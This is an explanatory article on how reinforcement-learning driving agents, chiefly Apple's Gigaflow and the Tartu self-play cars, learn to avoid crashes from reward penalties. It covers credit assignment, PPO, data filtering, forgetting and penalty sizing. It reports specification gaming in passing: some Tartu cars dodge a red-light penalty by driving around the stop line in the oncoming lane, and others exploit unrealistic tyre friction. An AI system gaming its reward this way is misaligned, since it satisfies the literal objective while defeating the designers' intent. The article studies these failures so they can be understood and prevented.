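# How reinforcement-learning agents learn to avoid crashes from reward alone, and how that learning goes wrong

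## What it means to learn safe behaviour from reward alone

Reinforcement learning is a form of machine learning in which a program acts, receives numerical rewards for what follows, and changes its behaviour to collect more of them. Researchers call the program the agent and its world the environment. The agent has to find out which actions are right by trying them, since nobody tells it, and the consequence of an action may arrive many actions later. The method became known for its use in board games and video games. Engineers now also apply it to robots, drones and cars, where a bad attempt can break something.

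A designer can give a simulated car a destination and a penalty for collisions, leave out most of what a driving instructor would teach, and see whether it learns to drive carefully. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) did something close to this at Apple in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, using a simulator called Gigaflow. At first their cars veered out of their lanes and crashed. The cars covered 1.6 billion simulated kilometres in one training run of under ten days. Once trained, they averaged 17.5 simulated years of driving between incidents, in a test that reduced the simulator's random disturbances and set every driver to favour safety.

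### One car on one road

In a simple example, a simulated car is on a straight road with a wall along one side and a destination about 200 metres ahead. Time advances in steps of a tenth of a second. At each step, the car receives an observation and picks an action. The simulator then moves everything on the road accordingly and gives the car a reward and a new observation.

*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) describes such a loop in full, for cars that learned on a digital map of Tartu, Estonia. The observation is a list of numbers rather than a camera image: the positions and speeds of the nearest 63 objects, the positions of the nearest 200 pieces of road, the car's own size and speed, its distance from the middle of the lane, and where it has to go next. The action combines one of 13 steering angles with one of 7 accelerations, giving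 91 possible actions per step. The reward is a single number. A car gains 0.25 for reaching a waypoint and loses C(1 + 0.1v) for hitting another vehicle, where v is its speed in metres per second and C is a weight between 0 and 1. With C = 1, a collision at 10 m/s (36 km/h) subtracts 2 points, as much as eight waypoints add. Other terms cover the road edge, red lights, lane keeping and harsh acceleration.

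An episode is one run from start to finish. In Tartu it lasts 20, 30 or 40 seconds, but if C is at least 0.5, a collision ends the episode early for the car involved. The policy is the rule that turns an observation into an action. It is usually a neural network, and it often gives each possible action a probability. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, about 600,000 of them in the Tartu cars, so that actions with good outcomes become more probable.

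The measure of a good outcome is the return, the sum of the rewards over the episode. Later rewards usually count for less, by a discount factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1 for each step of delay:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Suppose a car receives a reward of +1 for arriving, −1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, and that γ is 0.99, the value *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) used for agents in a set of small test worlds. At 10 steps per second, a car that arrives after 20 seconds has a return of 0.99²⁰⁰, about 0.13. A car that hits the wall after 3 seconds has a return of about −0.74, and one that never moves has a return of exactly 0. With γ at 0.999, the same arrival would give a return of 0.82, so a small change in γ can greatly change how much a distant event contributes to the return.

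The car cannot see its return in advance, but it can learn to estimate it. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, write the quantity to estimate as

V^π(s) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | the car starts in state s and follows policy π ]

where E stands for the average over everything that chance might do. The agent's running estimate of this number is its value function. Three seconds from the wall, the true value is −0.74 for a policy that is certain to hit it, and positive for a policy that steers away and arrives. The place is the same. The value differs because it depends on how the car will drive from there on.

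To learn from reward, the car must sometimes try actions without evidence that they are good, because if it only repeats what has earned reward so far, it will never find anything better. This is called exploration. In the crudest form, ε-greedy, the agent takes a random action with some small probability ε and its best-known action otherwise. A policy that assigns probabilities to actions explores whenever it happens to draw an unlikely one.

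### From scratch, with minimal instructions

Training from scratch starts with a randomly initialised policy and uses no demonstrations or earlier training. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) observes that most reinforcement-learning algorithms begin with no outside knowledge of the task, and most exploration methods do not account for the risk of an action.

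Minimal instructions are a reward with few terms and no rules about how to drive. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, use about the shortest version, which gives +1 for reaching the goal, −1 for a collision or for leaving the road, and 0 otherwise. They point out that an agent with these instructions may well learn to reach its destination in reverse, sideways or on the wrong side of the road, since the reward doesn't penalize any of these.

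Researchers disagree about what counts as a minimal reward. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues call their own reward "minimalistic", though it has terms for lane keeping, red lights, stop signs and harsh acceleration. Cornelisse and colleagues count nine individually tuned terms in it and cite it as an example of laborious reward engineering. "Minimalistic" is fair when the reward is compared with a full rulebook. But a reward for staying in the lane already gives an agent a good deal of information about driving, so the agent's success is weak evidence about what it could learn from collisions alone.

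Even when a car learns "from scratch", the designer decides what it can observe, which actions it has, how the simulated physics works and when an episode ends. When the Tartu cars struggled to stay aligned with the road, Sisask and colleagues replaced some of the sharpest steering angles with gentler ones, which added driving knowledge through the list of actions instead of the reward.

An older way to make a car drive safely is to write explicit rules for it. The Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that several driving simulators use for background traffic, sets a car's acceleration to keep a safe gap to the car ahead. Other rule systems impose hard constraints, such as a minimum distance that must hold at every step. Kushwaha and colleagues give the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety framework as an example for road vehicles. If the rules cover walls, a car that follows them avoids walls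 as reliably on the first encounter as on later ones.

Imitation learning uses no reward and instead fits the policy to recordings of human drivers. The policy can learn to brake for walls without ever hitting one, because the recorded drivers brake for them. But a car that drifts into a situation missing from the recordings has no example to copy, so robust imitation tends to need a great deal of data.

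Cornelisse and colleagues compared an imitator trained on 52 days of recorded driving with an agent trained from scratch, without copying human driving. Among replayed human traffic, the imitator caused a collision in 1.6 per cent of test scenarios and the from-scratch agent in 2.1 per cent. But the imitator got only 88.5 per cent of the way along its routes on average, while the from-scratch agent completed almost all of them. It is hard to call either way of learning safer on these figures.

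### Before the first collision

A first-time driver already knows that walls are solid and that hitting one hurts. An agent trained from scratch starts without this knowledge. In the Tartu simulator, the network receives the edge of the road as a few numbers, such as the position, direction and length of a line segment, and it receives lane centrelines in the same format. Even where the input marks which is which, the mark has no meaning for a network with random settings.

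Under the reward of +1, −1 and 0, every step before the first collision or arrival brings exactly 0, so experience does not help the agent until one of them happens. A car that has rolled towards the wall for three seconds has the same record of rewards as one that has rolled along open road for three seconds, and a learning algorithm that compares rewards has no basis for preferring either. Leike and colleagues make the general point that an agent that is still learning does not understand its environment and so cannot predict what its actions will cause.

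A more detailed reward reduces this problem somewhat. If the car also earns a small reward for keeping near the middle of its lane, it can learn to stay away from the wall before it has ever touched one. But that reward depends only on lane position, so it doesn't discourage a crash where the lane itself leads into danger.

A collision affects what an agent learns only through the penalty attached to it. Sisask and colleagues' simulator draws a random collision weight C for each car and gives it to the policy as an input. All the cars share one network and the same physics, yet some put avoiding collisions above everything else, while others largely ignore collisions and concentrate on keeping to their lane. When a car's C is close to zero, hitting another vehicle barely reduces its reward, and nothing else in its training makes up for the weak penalty.

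### Failures that look alike from outside

A learned driver can end up in a collision, or in some other behaviour that nobody wanted, for reasons that have little in common.

An agent may crash because it has not learned the danger yet, which is called an exploration accident. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested their cars at several stages of training on a highway where an obstruction narrows all lanes into one. After 100 million steps of experience, roughly a year of driving at the rate of their full run, the cars left their lanes and crashed. After a billion steps, they drove forward and avoided collisions, though most could not yet merge. The reward was suitable for this purpose and stayed the same throughout. The cars needed more practice, which included crashing.

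In specification gaming, the agent learns behaviour that the reward favours but the designer did not intend. The Tartu reward penalises crossing a stop line while the light is red, but the line spans only the lane that enters the junction, so some cars learned to avoid the penalty by driving around the line in the oncoming lane.

An agent can also learn behaviour that works in its training environment but fails in a different one. The simulation gap is the set of differences between simulator and reality that make a policy behave worse outside the simulator. Similar differences can exist between two simulators. When Sisask and colleagues moved their policies to CARLA, a more detailed driving simulator with more complicated steering and acceleration, the cars made no meaningful progress unless training had randomly varied how strongly each car responded to its controls. Other road users are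 also part of the environment. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), a benchmark study, cars that almost never caused a collision among copies of themselves did worse among cars that followed the Intelligent Driver Model.

Rewards help to tell these failures apart. A car that crashes while exploring scores badly, and further training tends to improve both its score and its driving. A car that games its reward scores well while it misbehaves, so further training may reinforce the misbehaviour. With a simulation gap, the car scores well during training and fails only when it later drives outside the simulator.

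Leike and colleagues give each of their test worlds a reward function, which the agent receives, and a performance function, which the agent never sees and which measures what the designers actually want. If the two functions differ, they call this a specification problem. If the functions are identical and the agent still does badly, they call it a robustness problem, a category that includes unsafe exploration and the shift from a simulator to the real world. The distinction is easy to apply in a small grid whose designers wrote both functions. For real driving, nobody has written down the performance function, and a designer who could do so would presumably use it as the reward.

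### Where the names come from

Research on safe learning grew partly out of work with expensive robots. García and Fernández define safe reinforcement learning as learning policies that maximise expected return in problems where it is important to perform reasonably, or to respect safety constraints, "during the learning and/or deployment processes". Under this definition, a method qualifies even if the agent behaves safely only after it has finished learning. Their survey divides methods into those that change what the agent maximises, such as its worst-case return instead of its average, and those that change how it explores, using a teacher or a measure of risk. Helicopter control was a recurring test. The winner of the helicopter task in a 2009 competition started from neural networks that copied error-free teachers, which indirectly reduced crashes.

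In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) included safe exploration in a wider list of problems that lead to AI accidents, and called it arguably the most studied of them. They ask that exploratory actions not cause harm that outweighs the long-term value of exploring. Leike and colleagues set a stricter standard, that the agent respect its safety constraints throughout the initial learning period. Under Amodei and colleagues' definition, denting a few bumpers may be acceptable if the agent learns to drive well, whereas a strict constraint against contact forbids any collision.

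Kushwaha and colleagues also want constraints to hold during training. However, the formalism they treat as prevalent usually limits the expected total cost, and an average can stay within its limit despite an occasional collision. They regard specifying the right reward as a complementary problem, because an agent can satisfy every stated constraint and still pursue the wrong goal.

That other problem has had several names. Amodei and colleagues called it reward hacking, in which a solution formally maximises the objective but "perverts the spirit of the designer's intent". Leike and colleagues called it reward gaming. In the DeepMind article *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) defined specification gaming as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. They had gathered around 60 examples, partly from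 existing lists, so the behaviour was already well documented. Sisask and colleagues still use "reward hacking" in 2026.

Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 definition of "specification" includes the training environment as well as the reward, so they count an agent that exploits a simulator bug as gaming. Under this definition, the same behaviour can be both gaming and a simulation gap. In early experiments, the Tartu cars took sharp curves at speeds that are impossible in the real world, until Sisask and colleagues limited the friction available to the tyres. This was gaming because the cars collected reward through a mistaken assumption about physics, and it was also a simulation gap because they would have slid off a real bend.

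## How a penalty after a crash becomes avoidance before it

The agent receives a crash penalty at the moment of contact, when the car can no longer steer away. The mistake that caused the crash may have happened several seconds earlier, at a step where the reward was 0. Credit assignment means dividing responsibility for a reward among the states and actions that came before it. Many reinforcement-learning methods do this by passing the penalty backwards through the agent's value estimates, so that states that tend to lead to a crash get low values.

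### Three cells and a wall

Take a road of three cells that ends at a wall. The car enters cell 1, drives through cells 2 and 3 and hits the wall. The crash costs 10 points, and every other step brings 0. The agent keeps one value estimate V for each cell, starting at 0. Each time the car leaves a cell, the learning algorithm moves that cell's estimate halfway towards what the car has just experienced, which is the reward plus the discounted estimate for the next cell:

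new V(cell) = V(cell) + 0.5 × [ reward + 0.9 × V(next cell) − V(cell) ]

Here 0.5 is the learning rate and 0.9 is the discount factor γ. On the first drive, the bracket is 0 for cells 1 and 2, because the car receives no reward there and the next cell's estimate is still 0. For cell 3, the bracket is just the crash penalty of −10, because the crash ends the episode, so the estimate drops to −5. On the second drive, cell 3's estimate is now −5, so cell 2's estimate falls by 0.5 × 0.9 × 5, to −2.25. Cell 1's estimate first changes on the third drive.

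| After crash | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 (next to the wall) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −5 |
| 2 | 0 | −2.25 | −7.5 |
| 3 | −1.01 | −4.5 | −8.75 |
| 10 | −7.66 | −8.90 | −9.99 |
| in the limit | −8.1 | −9 | −10 |

Each cell's value approaches a limit, which is the penalty discounted once for each extra cell of distance from the wall. The penalty's effect spreads back one cell per crash because the algorithm updates the cells in driving order. At ten steps per second, a car that starts three seconds from the wall is 30 cells away, so it would have to crash 30 times before the value of its starting cell changed. If the algorithm stored the whole drive and updated the cells backwards from the wall, a single crash would change all three cells, to −1.01, −2.25 and −5.

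An agent can use these values to choose between actions. Suppose cell 2 also has a turn onto a side street with a return of 0. After one crash, driving on from cell 2 has an estimated return of 0.9 × −5 = −4.5, so an agent that compares the two options takes the side street, one cell before the place where it crashed.

The limits in the table hold only for a car that keeps driving at the wall. Once the car reliably turns off at cell 2, the estimates for cells 1 and 2 climb back towards 0, because those cells no longer lead to a crash. Cell 3 keeps its last value, since the car never goes there again.

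### From low values to rarer actions

The Gigaflow and Tartu cars both learn by proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient method. These methods adjust the probabilities of actions directly and use the value function as a baseline. The advantage A of an action is the return that followed it minus the return the value function predicted for that state.

Turning off at cell 2 is worth 0 and driving on is worth −9. If a car does each half the time, an accurate value for the cell is −4.5. Driving on then has an advantage of −4.5, and turning off has an advantage of +4.5 even though it earns no reward.

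PPO collects a batch of driving and then changes the policy so as to maximise the average, over all the actions in the batch, of

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )

where ρ is the action's new probability divided by its old one, and clip keeps ρ between the two limits. When A is negative, the only way to raise this quantity is to lower ρ, which makes the action rarer. The clipping limits how far that goes in one round. With ε at 0.2, the value in Gigaflow, the gain stops once the action has lost a fifth of its probability, so driving on would fall from 50 per cent to about 40. The car then drives again and PPO repeats the comparison with fresh data.

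In practice, the advantage also includes prediction errors from later steps, weighted less the later they occur. In Gigaflow, the weight falls by about 5 per cent with each 0.3-second step. The advantage of an action taken three seconds before a collision therefore includes about 59 per cent of the prediction error at impact, so one crash can discourage a whole sequence of actions.

After a single crash, the method penalizes helpful actions along with harmful ones. If a car turns too late, has to brake hard and still hits the wall, the penalty counts against the braking as well as the late turn. Only other drives, in which braking prevented a collision and so earned a positive advantage, can correct this. This is one reason learning from reward alone takes so much driving.

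### Gigaflow's cars and their reward

For Gigaflow, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues trained a single policy from scratch in 38,400 simulated worlds, which ran in parallel on one machine with eight graphics processors. Each world had up to 150 road users. The policy trained by self-play, which means that copies of it controlled the other road users too. It controls cars, lorries, bicycles and pedestrians, and learns from what happens to all of them.

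The machine simulated 4.4 billion transitions an hour, where a transition is one step by one road user. The full run was a trillion transitions, or about 9,500 years of driving, and covered 1.6 billion kilometres. It cost at most about $8,000, based on the paper's estimate of less than $5 per million kilometres at public cloud prices.

The simulator stretches, shears and mirrors eight synthetic road maps into 128 variants. Each car starts at a random place and has to reach a random destination, often through waypoints. It receives the positions, sizes and speeds of up to 20 nearby road users, but not their goals. Its 12 possible actions change its forward and sideways acceleration. The policy and the value function are separate networks, each with about three million parameters.

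As in the Tartu simulator, most terms of the reward have a random weight, here called w, which the policy receives as an input.

| What the car does | Reward | Range of w |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches a waypoint, or its destination at under 3 m/s | +1 | fixed |
| Hits a vehicle or pedestrian while moving at v m/s | −(w + 0.1v) | 0 to 3 |
| Leaves the road | −w | 0 to 3 |
| Crosses a stop line on red | −w | 0 to 1 |
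| Exceeds a limit on acceleration or jerk | −w per step and limit | 0 to 0.1 |
| Faces against its lane | −w per second, and up to v times as much again | 0.00025 to 0.025 |
| Strays from its preferred line in the lane | about −w per metre and second | 0.00025 to 0.0075 |
| Drives along the lane at over 2.5 m/s | up to +0.0025 per second | fixed |
| Reverses | −w per second | 0.00025 to 0.0075 |
| Moves or accelerates at all | −0.000025 per second | fixed |

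The paper's main text also lists a penalty for running stop signs, but the definition in its appendix mentions only red lights. Sisask and colleagues, who tried to rebuild the system, could not tell which was right.

Most of the reward terms for good driving are small. A car that drives forward for a whole six-minute episode earns at most 0.9 from the speed term, less than it gets for one waypoint. A collision at 10 m/s subtracts 1 to 4 points, depending on the car's weight, so the designers did not have to choose a single penalty.

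The random weights vary how the cars drive, and the simulator also makes some cars drive badly. Up to 5 per cent of cars are at times unable to see other vehicles, and up to 10 per cent brake sharply for no reason. Training excludes the experience of these cars, but the other cars still have to cope with them.

### What the cars learned, and when

The lane-closure test shows the order in which skills appeared. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues ran it 100 times at each of five stages of training, with copies of the policy driving all the cars. The cars that still crashed had 10⁸ transitions behind them, which the machine simulates in less than a minute and a half. At 10⁹, when the cars could avoid collisions, only those on the right got past the obstruction, because the others could not merge across several lanes. Merging came in the later stages:

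- After 5 × 10⁹, merging begins to work, though cars in the leftmost lane usually fail.
- After 10¹⁰, cars from the left lane sometimes get through.
- After 10¹¹, roughly a day of computing, all of them get through without incident.

In a harder test, road closures forced three streams of traffic to merge into one without traffic lights. The cars did not all succeed reliably until the end of the run, after 10¹² transitions.

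So the cars learned to avoid collisions long before they learned to get past one another. This fits how credit assignment works, since a collision soon follows the actions that cause it, while the benefit of letting another car in comes later and depends on what several drivers do. The cars may also have been safe early on partly because they drove slowly. They covered about 3 million kilometres in the first 10¹⁰ transitions, which works out at roughly one metre per second.

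The value network shows more directly how low values spread from crashes to the positions before them. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues placed an imaginary car at every position on a stretch of road, pointing along the lane, and recorded the value that the network assigned to each. Positions before a sharp bend have a lower value when the car is moving at 72 km/h than at 36 km/h. Near another vehicle moving at 36 km/h, a stationary car has a low value in front of the vehicle, where it is about to be hit. If the imaginary car is the faster of the two, the low values are behind the vehicle, where the car is about to hit it, and they become lower as the difference in speed grows. Like cells 1 and 2, these are positions where no crash has happened yet but one tends to follow.

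An obstruction 156 metres ahead also lowered the value of the road leading to it, and the car took another route, even though it has no separate planning module. The map shows the value network's estimates, but a separate network chooses the actions, and the two can respond differently. For example, when a car speeds towards a queue at a red light, the value estimate for a driver in the queue falls, but that driver's action may not change if there is no way to escape.

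### How well they drive

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested the finished policy, without further training, on three benchmarks built by other groups. On CARLA, it averaged 94.7 out of 100 over three sets of routes, each one to three kilometres long, against 88.3 for the best earlier driver. On nuPlan, which recreates short scenes from recorded traffic, it scored 93.8 against 92.2. On Waymax, another simulator built on recorded scenes, it collided in 0.43 per cent of scenarios, against 4.59 per cent for the best earlier policy, which imitated human drivers.

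The policy trained on variants of CARLA's maps, so the CARLA roads were not entirely new to it. The nuPlan and Waymax roads were new, but those scenes last only 8 to 14 seconds.

The policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 Waymax scenarios. The researchers reviewed each one and judged five to be avoidable and the policy's fault. They attributed the rest to other cars swerving into the policy's car or to scenarios that began with vehicles already overlapping. On nuPlan, they judged none of the 15 collisions to be the policy's fault. The researchers were evaluating their own system, but they published videos of every case.

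Later work supports the main result, with some qualifications. Wu, Rangesh and colleagues (2026), in *TerraZero*, also trained by self-play from scratch and reported a score of 94.19 on the same nuPlan test, slightly above Gigaflow's. The Tartu policies did far worse on CARLA. Their Transformer, which avoided collisions better than their other network, scored 29 on the benchmark's test routes, where Gigaflow scored 93. It lost points mainly at red lights and stop signs and by leaving its route. But its rate of collisions with other vehicles was close to Gigaflow's, lower on one set of routes and slightly higher on the other two, after 57 years of simulated driving rather than Gigaflow's 9,500. Sisask and colleagues counted 15 such collisions, including three in which another car hit the Transformer's car from behind. Avoiding other cars seems to be among the easier things to learn from a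 penalty, and a policy can learn it without learning the rest of good driving.

Self-play may matter less than Gigaflow's success suggests. *DriveZero* (2026) compared a policy trained by self-play with one trained as the only learner among other traffic, using the same simulator and PPO objective. Across six evaluations, the self-play versions did about as well on average and had no consistent advantage, despite receiving twice as many updates. The weakness among unfamiliar drivers that *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* found in self-play cars also persisted after 100 billion training steps.

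### Three million kilometres

Gigaflow's cars drove for 17.5 simulated years, or more than 3 million kilometres, between incidents, counting any collision or departure from the road. For this test, besides calming the simulator and favouring safety, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues put 50 cars in each world, all driven by the same policy, and replaced the randomised traffic lights with a conventional system. They also had each car perceive vehicles as 10 centimetres larger on each side and make 15 decisions a second, compared with about three in training. They had already fixed rare simulator bugs that would otherwise have caused most of the few incidents counted.

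The paper notes that human drivers in the United States average about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash. The figure for the simulated cars is nearly four times as high, but this ratio doesn't measure relative safety because the two figures count different events under different conditions.

The comparison makes the simulated cars look worse in one way, because their count includes every touch and every wheel off the road, while the American figure misses many minor bumps that are never reported to the police. Most of the other differences make the simulated cars look better. Each one met only copies of itself, all on their most cautious settings, and never the tired, drunk and hurried drivers that people share the road with. The simulator also gave each car the positions and speeds of its neighbours directly, so it didn't have to see them through rain and darkness as people do.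 The simulated cars averaged about 20 km/h on a handful of synthetic maps, whereas the American total includes motorways.

The human crash rate also depends heavily on what it covers. The same paper cites a study of ride-hail drivers in San Francisco that found one crash per 24,800 kilometres, 33 times the rate in the earlier human figure. The 3 million kilometres are good evidence that self-play can make crashes extremely rare in simulation, but they don't establish how safe the policy is relative to human drivers.

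### When crashes disappear from the data

The agent learns less from each hour of driving as it gets better at driving. In the side-street example, once the car turns off 999 times in 1,000, the value of cell 2 has risen to −0.009. A turn then has an advantage of only +0.009, so the agent learns almost nothing from it, while the rare drive into the wall has an advantage of about −9. A batch of 1,000 drives contains one crash on average, but more than a third of such batches contain none.

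*"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022) describes a general problem that arises when only a tiny share of the data is informative. The estimate of how to change the policy is still right on average, but its variance is large, so a large error in one batch can change the policy for the worse.

Gigaflow deals with this by discarding most of the data. After each round of driving, the algorithm computes the advantage of every transition and drops those whose absolute advantage is below 1 per cent of a running average of the largest one. In the side-street example, the threshold would be about 0.09. The filter would keep the single crash and remove all 999 turns, which would lose roughly a thousandth of the total change to the policy if the policy has one adjustable number per action. In Gigaflow, the filter removed about 80 per cent of transitions over the whole run, and more than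 90 per cent early on. Training speed rose from 0.53 million to 1.2 million steps per second because the compute-intensive part of training processed only the remaining transitions.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also trained with and without the filter on about 30 per cent of the full computing budget. Without it, the policy levelled off at a much lower score on one set of CARLA routes, and the cars ran out of time on up to 5 per cent of their goals. The researchers had expected the filter only to speed up training and were surprised that it also improved the final policy.

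That second benefit is less certain than the first. Their charts compare the two versions by hours of training, and the version with the filter gets through about twice as much driving per hour. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separated the effect of filtering from the effect of extra practice in a strategy game. It kept the top 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent of the data by advantage, with five runs of each. After 24 hours, the filtered agents were 150 to 250 points stronger than the unfiltered ones on Elo, the rating scale used in chess. For the same amount of play, however, all the agents had learned about equally well, so the gain came from updates that took less computation.

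Discarding too much data can also make training worse. *RL-IF* (2026) filters PPO data by its estimated influence on training. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, a discard ratio of 50 per cent gave worse results than no filtering, while ratios of 10 to 20 per cent worked best. On Ant, a four-legged robot, every ratio tested helped. Gigaflow's 80 per cent is not directly comparable because its filter selects by advantage, but the HalfCheetah result suggests that such a high ratio may not suit other tasks.

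Wu and colleagues use a softer version in their driving system. It samples stretches of driving at random, favouring those with large advantages, and then reweights them to correct for the uneven selection. Both methods only make better use of crashes that have already occurred, so these systems also depend on noise, reckless drivers and, in TerraZero, scripted crash sites and jaywalkers to keep creating dangerous situations.

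### Dangers the agent no longer meets

When crashes no longer appear in the data, the agent may also lose what it has learned about them. This cannot happen in the three-cell example, because the estimate for cell 3 is stored in a table and doesn't change while the car stays away from that cell. A neural network uses the same adjustable numbers to compute the values of all places, so an update based on safe driving can also change its output for the edge of a cliff.

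*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) showed that deep Q-networks, then a leading method for playing video games, can forget dangers they have learned to avoid. These networks estimate the value of each action and train on samples from a store of past experience. Once the agent avoids a danger, new, uneventful experience gradually pushes the old accidents out of the store. A larger penalty doesn't help, because it disappears along with them. Even if the store keeps everything, accidents become a vanishingly small share of it. The agent then drifts back to the danger, has another accident, and repeats the cycle of learning and forgetting.

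In the test game Adventure Seeker, a player stands on a hill and can step left or right, with some random slippage. The reward at each step is the player's height, which increases to the right, but a player who goes too far right falls off and the episode ends. The best policy is to climb to a certain point and stay around there. The network quickly found a good policy, but with further training it collapsed into always moving right, because in nearly all its recent experience, being further right had earned more reward. On Cart-Pole, a standard task of balancing a pole on a cart, the network also kept failing, eventually at a constant rate.

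Their remedy, intrinsic fear, adds a second network that predicts the probability F of a catastrophe within the next few steps. It trains on equal numbers of safe states and danger states, and the danger states, which are the last few before each past catastrophe, stay in a store of their own permanently. The first network then learns from a lowered target:

new target = usual target − λ × F(next state)

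where λ sets the strength of the fear. On Adventure Seeker, all the agents with this addition stopped falling within 14 runs.

On Cart-Pole, when only the last five steps before a failure counted as danger states, some runs still failed often because it was already too late to save the pole. Counting the last 20 steps gave the agent enough time to act. Showing the network its past catastrophes more often, with no other change, did not improve on the ordinary version.

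The method can lower average reward, but Lipton and colleagues bound the loss. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy enters the danger zone with probability at most ε, a perfect fear model lowers average reward by at most λε. The designer must also be able to recognise a catastrophe after it happens. On the Atari game Seaquest, the fearful agent scored more points but died about as often as before.

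It is unclear how far this applies to Gigaflow. PPO keeps no long-term store and discards each batch after a few passes, which should make forgetting easier, but the cars became safer throughout the lane-closure test. Scale may be part of the reason. The system simulates about 1,850 kilometres of driving per second, so even at one incident per 3 million kilometres, a new one would occur roughly every 27 minutes, and training is much rougher than the test that produced that figure. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues report no direct test of forgetting.

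More recent studies of forgetting mostly concern a different situation, in which the environment itself changes. *On the Design of Safe Continual RL Methods* (2025) found that constrained policy optimization, which limits a separately counted safety cost, forgot more than PPO with elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which resists changes to the network settings that mattered most for earlier conditions. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026) reports that current safe methods tend to forget heavily, and that methods built to remember often do not account for safety. Protecting the settings associated with safe behaviour was not enough to prevent safety violations. A variant called Safe EWC had the lowest safety cost and the second-lowest forgetting in one set of tasks, but it collected less reward.

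*Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) describes a method closer to intrinsic fear. The method uses all the agent's experience, under old policies as well as the current one, to estimate how safe each state is, and adds this estimate to the agent's observations. For example, driving in the wrong lane of a two-lane road is dangerous under any policy, so an old accident there is still informative after the policy has changed.

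## How heavily a crash should count

On the three-cell road, the crash penalty was 10 points, but the car would have learned the same behaviour from a penalty of 1 or 1,000, because it had nothing to gain by driving on. On an ordinary trip, the car also earns a reward for arriving, so its behaviour depends on how large the penalty is compared with that reward. The car may learn to drive recklessly if the penalty is too small, or to stay parked if it is too large.

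### Driving or staying parked

Suppose that arriving earns 1 point, a crash costs C points and ends the trip, and staying parked earns 0. If the car crashes on a fraction p of its trips, its average return from driving is

(1 − p) × 1 − p × C = 1 − p(1 + C)

Driving is better than parking only if this is above 0, so p must be below 1/(1 + C). The table compares a beginner, who crashes on 60 per cent of trips, with a skilled driver, who crashes on 1 per cent.

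| Crash penalty C | Driving pays if the crash rate is below | Beginner's average return | Skilled driver's average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | +0.1 | +0.985 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.2 | +0.98 |
| 9 | 10% | −5.0 | +0.90 |
| 99 | 1% | −59 | 0 |

The thresholds here depend only on the ratio of the penalty to the reward. A reward of 10 for arriving and a penalty of 90 for crashing would give the same ones as a reward of 1 and a penalty of 9.

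With C at 9, a beginner does better to stay parked, because driving loses 5 points on average. But it can only become a better driver by driving. If it starts by driving on half its trips, its average return is −2.5, so parking has an advantage of +2.5 and driving −2.5. Each round of training then makes driving rarer. The car would have to bring its crash rate below 10 per cent before driving scored better than parking, but it gets less and less practice, so it learns to stay parked before it learns to drive well.

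Such an agent is often called frozen. Its policy is a local optimum, meaning no small change improves it, although a very different policy would do much better. In milder forms, a car may creep along or wait at a junction for a gap that never seems large enough. Work on SEA-Nav, a robot navigation method, also found that heavy collision penalties make robots move too cautiously.

In the example so far, the penalty C can affect whether a car drives, but not how carefully it drives. The return from driving, 1 − p(1 + C), is highest when p is lowest, even if C is 0, because a car that crashes never collects its point for arriving. The size of the penalty affects how the car drives only when careful driving has a drawback, such as a longer journey.

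Suppose that every second on the road costs 0.001 points. A careful trip takes 60 seconds and ends in a crash once in 1,000 times. A hurried trip takes 40 seconds and ends in a crash once in 100 times. If a crashed trip counts as taking the full time, the average returns are:

| Crash penalty C | Careful trip | Hurried trip |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9385 | 0.945 |
| 9 | 0.930 | 0.860 |

With the crash penalty C at 0.5, a skilled driver earns slightly more reward by hurrying, which saves 20 seconds but makes crashes ten times as frequent. This penalty was low enough to let the beginner practise. A penalty high enough to make the skilled driver careful would have kept the beginner parked.

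The two kinds of trip are equally good when C is about 1.2. Above that, the careful trip is better, so raising C further does not change the choice. This may be why increasing the weight for leaving the road beyond about 0.25 changed little in the Tartu simulator. A more cautious setting also does not guarantee fewer collisions. On BehaviorBench, a driving benchmark, the cautious policy collided slightly more often than the normal one.

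The random collision weights in Gigaflow and the Tartu simulator may keep cars from freezing, because all the cars share one network. Cars with a low weight have an incentive to keep driving even when they drive badly, and what the network learns from them can help the cars with a high weight.

### When a crash ends the episode

A crash that ends the episode lowers the agent's total reward by more than the stated penalty, because the agent also loses the reward it could have earned afterwards. In the drive-or-park example, the difference between arriving and crashing is 1 + C, where C is the penalty and 1 is the lost reward for arriving.

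This hidden penalty depends on how much of the trip is left. A Tartu car with eight waypoints ahead of it can still earn 2 points, so if a crash ends its episode, it loses up to 2 points on top of the collision penalty. Just before the last waypoint, it loses only an extra 0.25. The simulator ends the episode only for cars whose collision weight is at least 0.5. A car with a weight of 0.49 can therefore keep collecting waypoints after a collision, while a car with a weight of 0.51 can't, although their stated penalties are almost identical.

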